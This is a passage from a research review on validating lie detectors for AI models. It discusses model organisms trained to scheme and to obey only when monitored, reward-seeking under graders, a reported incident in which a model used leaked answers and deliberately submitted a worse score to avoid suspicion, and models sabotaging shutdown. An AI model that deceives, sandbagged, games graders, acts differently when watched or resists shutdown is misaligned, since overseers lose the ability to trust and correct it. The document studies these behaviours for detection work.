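Here W₀ is the original weights, W₁ is the organism's, and q is the share that comes from the organism. With one organism biased about age, lowering q from 1 to 0.8 left the bias about as strong, at roughly three cases in four, and it became too weak only at 0.6 and below. Over the whole range, moving towards the original raised the organism's medical accuracy from 0.82 to 0.97 of the original model's. Wang and colleagues, unlike Minder and colleagues, advise against mixing in chat data unless there is a particular need, because their organisms picked up its style. With chat data mixed in, 11.1 per cent of the reasoning came as bullet lists, compared with 1.5 per cent in the original model.

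*Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (2026) reports that further training on harmless data, used as a repair, could preserve a model's abilities while erasing the behaviour the researchers had planted.

Mitrani Hadida, Jaworski and colleagues (2026), in *Training Natural Schemers*, tried to produce deceptive behaviour without showing the model an example of it. They describe a trade-off between how reliably a purpose-built model shows a behaviour and how plausibly ordinary training would produce it, and they chose plausibility. They used 11,298 invented documents and several hundred example tasks to give Kimi K2.6, an openly available model, a goal of helping as many users as possible over time, and to teach it to treat rules as means to an end and recognise signs of monitoring. None of the documents mentioned oversight, and the lessons about monitoring showed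 the model acting the same way whether or not anyone was watching.

They then set it tasks with a company policy that conflicted with helping the user. In one, a sales agent had to push an expensive plan on people who needed only the free one. In another, the model had to hand questions about biology and computer security to a weaker model. In the third, it had to skip fixing errors in a programmer's code if the programmer was not a paying customer. A file in each environment showed whether anyone was monitoring the session. Before the next stage of training, the organism and a control model without the planted traits obeyed the policy at these rates:

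| Task | Organism, monitored | Organism, unmonitored | Control, monitored | Control, unmonitored |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 9.9% | 0.0% | 47.3% | 12.1% |
| Passing on questions | 19.4% | 1.4% | 95.8% | 95.8% |
| Code errors | 1.0% | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.5% |

Mitrani Hadida and colleagues next used reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever behaviour earns a reward. They rewarded good work and obedience to the policy only in monitored sessions, so always obeying earned the same reward as obeying only when monitored. After this training, the organism obeyed 43 to 95 percentage points more often in monitored sessions than in unmonitored ones, up from 1 to 18 points before. The control, given the same training, showed no such dependence on monitoring in two of the three tasks and some in the third.

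In the table, the control has the larger gap on the sales task, 35 points against 10, so a researcher who looked only at behaviour might have mistaken it for the schemer. Mitrani Hadida and colleagues told the two models apart by having an AI judge read their reasoning. The control mostly obeyed because the policy required it, while the organism mostly obeyed to avoid being shut down, so that it could help later users.

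This is closer to deception that arises by itself than anything in AuditBench, but the researchers still chose the traits and worded the requests to get as many runs as possible in which the model reasoned like this. The result held up fully on one other model, partly on a second, and not on the Nemotron models.

### Labels from written reasoning

A model sometimes writes in its chain of thought that it intends to mislead someone. Researchers can use such statements to sort transcripts that nobody constructed into deceptive and honest groups, as psychologists use an interview or a failed memory test to sort litigants. Smith and colleagues accept these labels as sound for current models, but object that the labels miss what they call non-verbal deception, in which the reasoning does not reveal the intent. Transcripts with this kind of deception are wrongly placed in the honest group.

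The effect on a comparison between detectors can be large. Suppose 100 of 1,000 transcripts are deceptive, and the reasoning reveals the deception in 60 of them. A probe catches 80 per cent of those 60 and 80 per cent of the other 40, and wrongly flags 18 of the 900 honest transcripts. A monitor that reads the reasoning catches 57 of the 60 but only 2 of the other 40, and wrongly flags 9 honest transcripts.

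| | Probe | Monitor that reads the reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| True sensitivity | 80% | 59% |
| Sensitivity measured with reasoning labels | 80% | 95% |
| True false-positive rate | 2.0% | 1.0% |
| False-positive rate measured with reasoning labels | 5.3% | 1.2% |

The probe catches more deception than the monitor, but on these labels the monitor seems better in every respect, and each silent liar the probe catches is scored as an error by the probe. Faust described the same problem with a validity test that catches careful feigners whom the TOMM misses.

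Removing the reasoning before running the detector solves only half of the problem. Hollinsworth and colleagues did this, but they had kept only lies in which the reasoning revealed the goal, so their probe's results on hidden goals come only from models that had just spelled out what they were hiding. It is not known whether the probe would do as well on lies in which the reasoning did not reveal the goal.

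Figures in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, by Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues at Apollo Research and OpenAI (2026), suggest how many cases such labels might miss. The researchers tested versions of OpenAI's o3 model, saved partway through training and before any safety training, for reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model does what it believes its grader (the automated process that scores its work) will reward, instead of what the user or developer wants. Two of these versions wrote about the grader in 30 to 32 per cent of transcripts, but took the action that suited the grader in 39 to 42 per cent. So even if every transcript that mentioned the grader ended in such an action, at least a sixth of the actions came without any mention. Some of those may have suited the grader by accident. Højmark and colleagues also warn that the reasoning often does not lead clearly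 to the final action, so the labels can also flag cases that are not reward-seeking.

### Incidents that leave a record

When a model acts as an agent, opening files and running programs, researchers can examine what it does as well as what it writes. Smith and colleagues regard an action that contradicts an assertion as the most convincing sign of deception, and think agents may therefore make better test cases than chatbots. The closest equivalent in malingering research is a video of a claimant lifting furniture a week after reporting that he could not bend.

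Højmark and colleagues cite an example from Anthropic's system card for Claude Mythos, which reports the company's tests of the model. The model had gained unauthorised access to the correct answers for a task. It then deliberately submitted a worse solution, because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". Nobody had told it to do this. Records of the files a model opened and the work it submitted can establish such conduct even if its reasoning does not mention it.

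Records of what a model did are weaker evidence of why it did it. Gupta and colleagues discuss experiments in which some models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism despite instructions to allow the shutdown. The first researchers saw this as a sign of self-preservation. Two others later traced much of the behaviour to ambiguous instructions and the models' drive to finish the task. A detector that did not flag those runs may have been working properly.

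Incidents also come to light because somebody noticed them, so a detector's score on them would describe deception that could be caught by other means. The models involved may be the clumsy ones, like definite malingerers who score below chance. Specificity can't be measured from incidents alone. A developer would also have to run the detector on the same model's ordinary sessions, preferably including some where it opened unusual files for good reasons. This should be feasible even for probes, since a developer that has kept the model and the transcripts can feed the text back in and recompute the activations.

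### One model under two incentives

Psychologists cannot test the same person both with and without a lawsuit, so they compare groups of different people. AI researchers, however, can vary the incentive for a single model. Mitrani Hadida did this with a monitoring file. Højmark and colleagues used another method on a tendency that had developed during training without anyone planting it.

They made two copies of a model and trained them on matching sets of invented documents. One set described a grader that rewards finishing the task and a company leadership that prefers honesty, while the other reversed the two preferences. The copies then faced a coding task in which the model had made a promise to a supervisor and could finish only by breaking it. The percentages that broke the promise were:

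| Version of o3 | Believes the grader rewards finishing | Believes the grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier in training | 40% | 24% |
| Later in training | 87% | 9% |

With about 300 runs for each figure, chance cannot explain the 78-point gap in the later version. The comparison with the earlier version is harder to interpret because both sets of documents there pushed promise-breaking well below its usual rate, which may have narrowed the gap. This probably happened because any document about honesty brings honesty to mind. The researchers also found the growing preference for the grader in coding tasks unrelated to promises, where it affected choices such as which quotation marks to use.

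They planted these beliefs with documents because models can recognise a prompt that states them as a pretence. In transcripts they chose as examples, one model did what the user wanted because it expected graders to reward this, and another treated a stated grader preference as a trap. Examinees who recognise a validity test behave similarly.

The paired copies would make a demanding test for a lie detector. Both have had the same kind of fine-tuning, so a detector that only reacts to narrow training should flag them equally. Researchers can see the outcome of each run, so they would not have to guess the base rates, as they do in mixed-group validation. They should still compare runs within each copy as well as between the two, because the two sets of documents differ in content and a probe might only detect which set a model has read.

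The result also partly meets the standard that Smith and colleagues set, because the model's conduct changed with what it expected to happen. But its expectations were about the grader's reward. The poker player's bluff depends on what her opponent will believe, and the experiment did not vary what the supervisor would believe about the broken promise.
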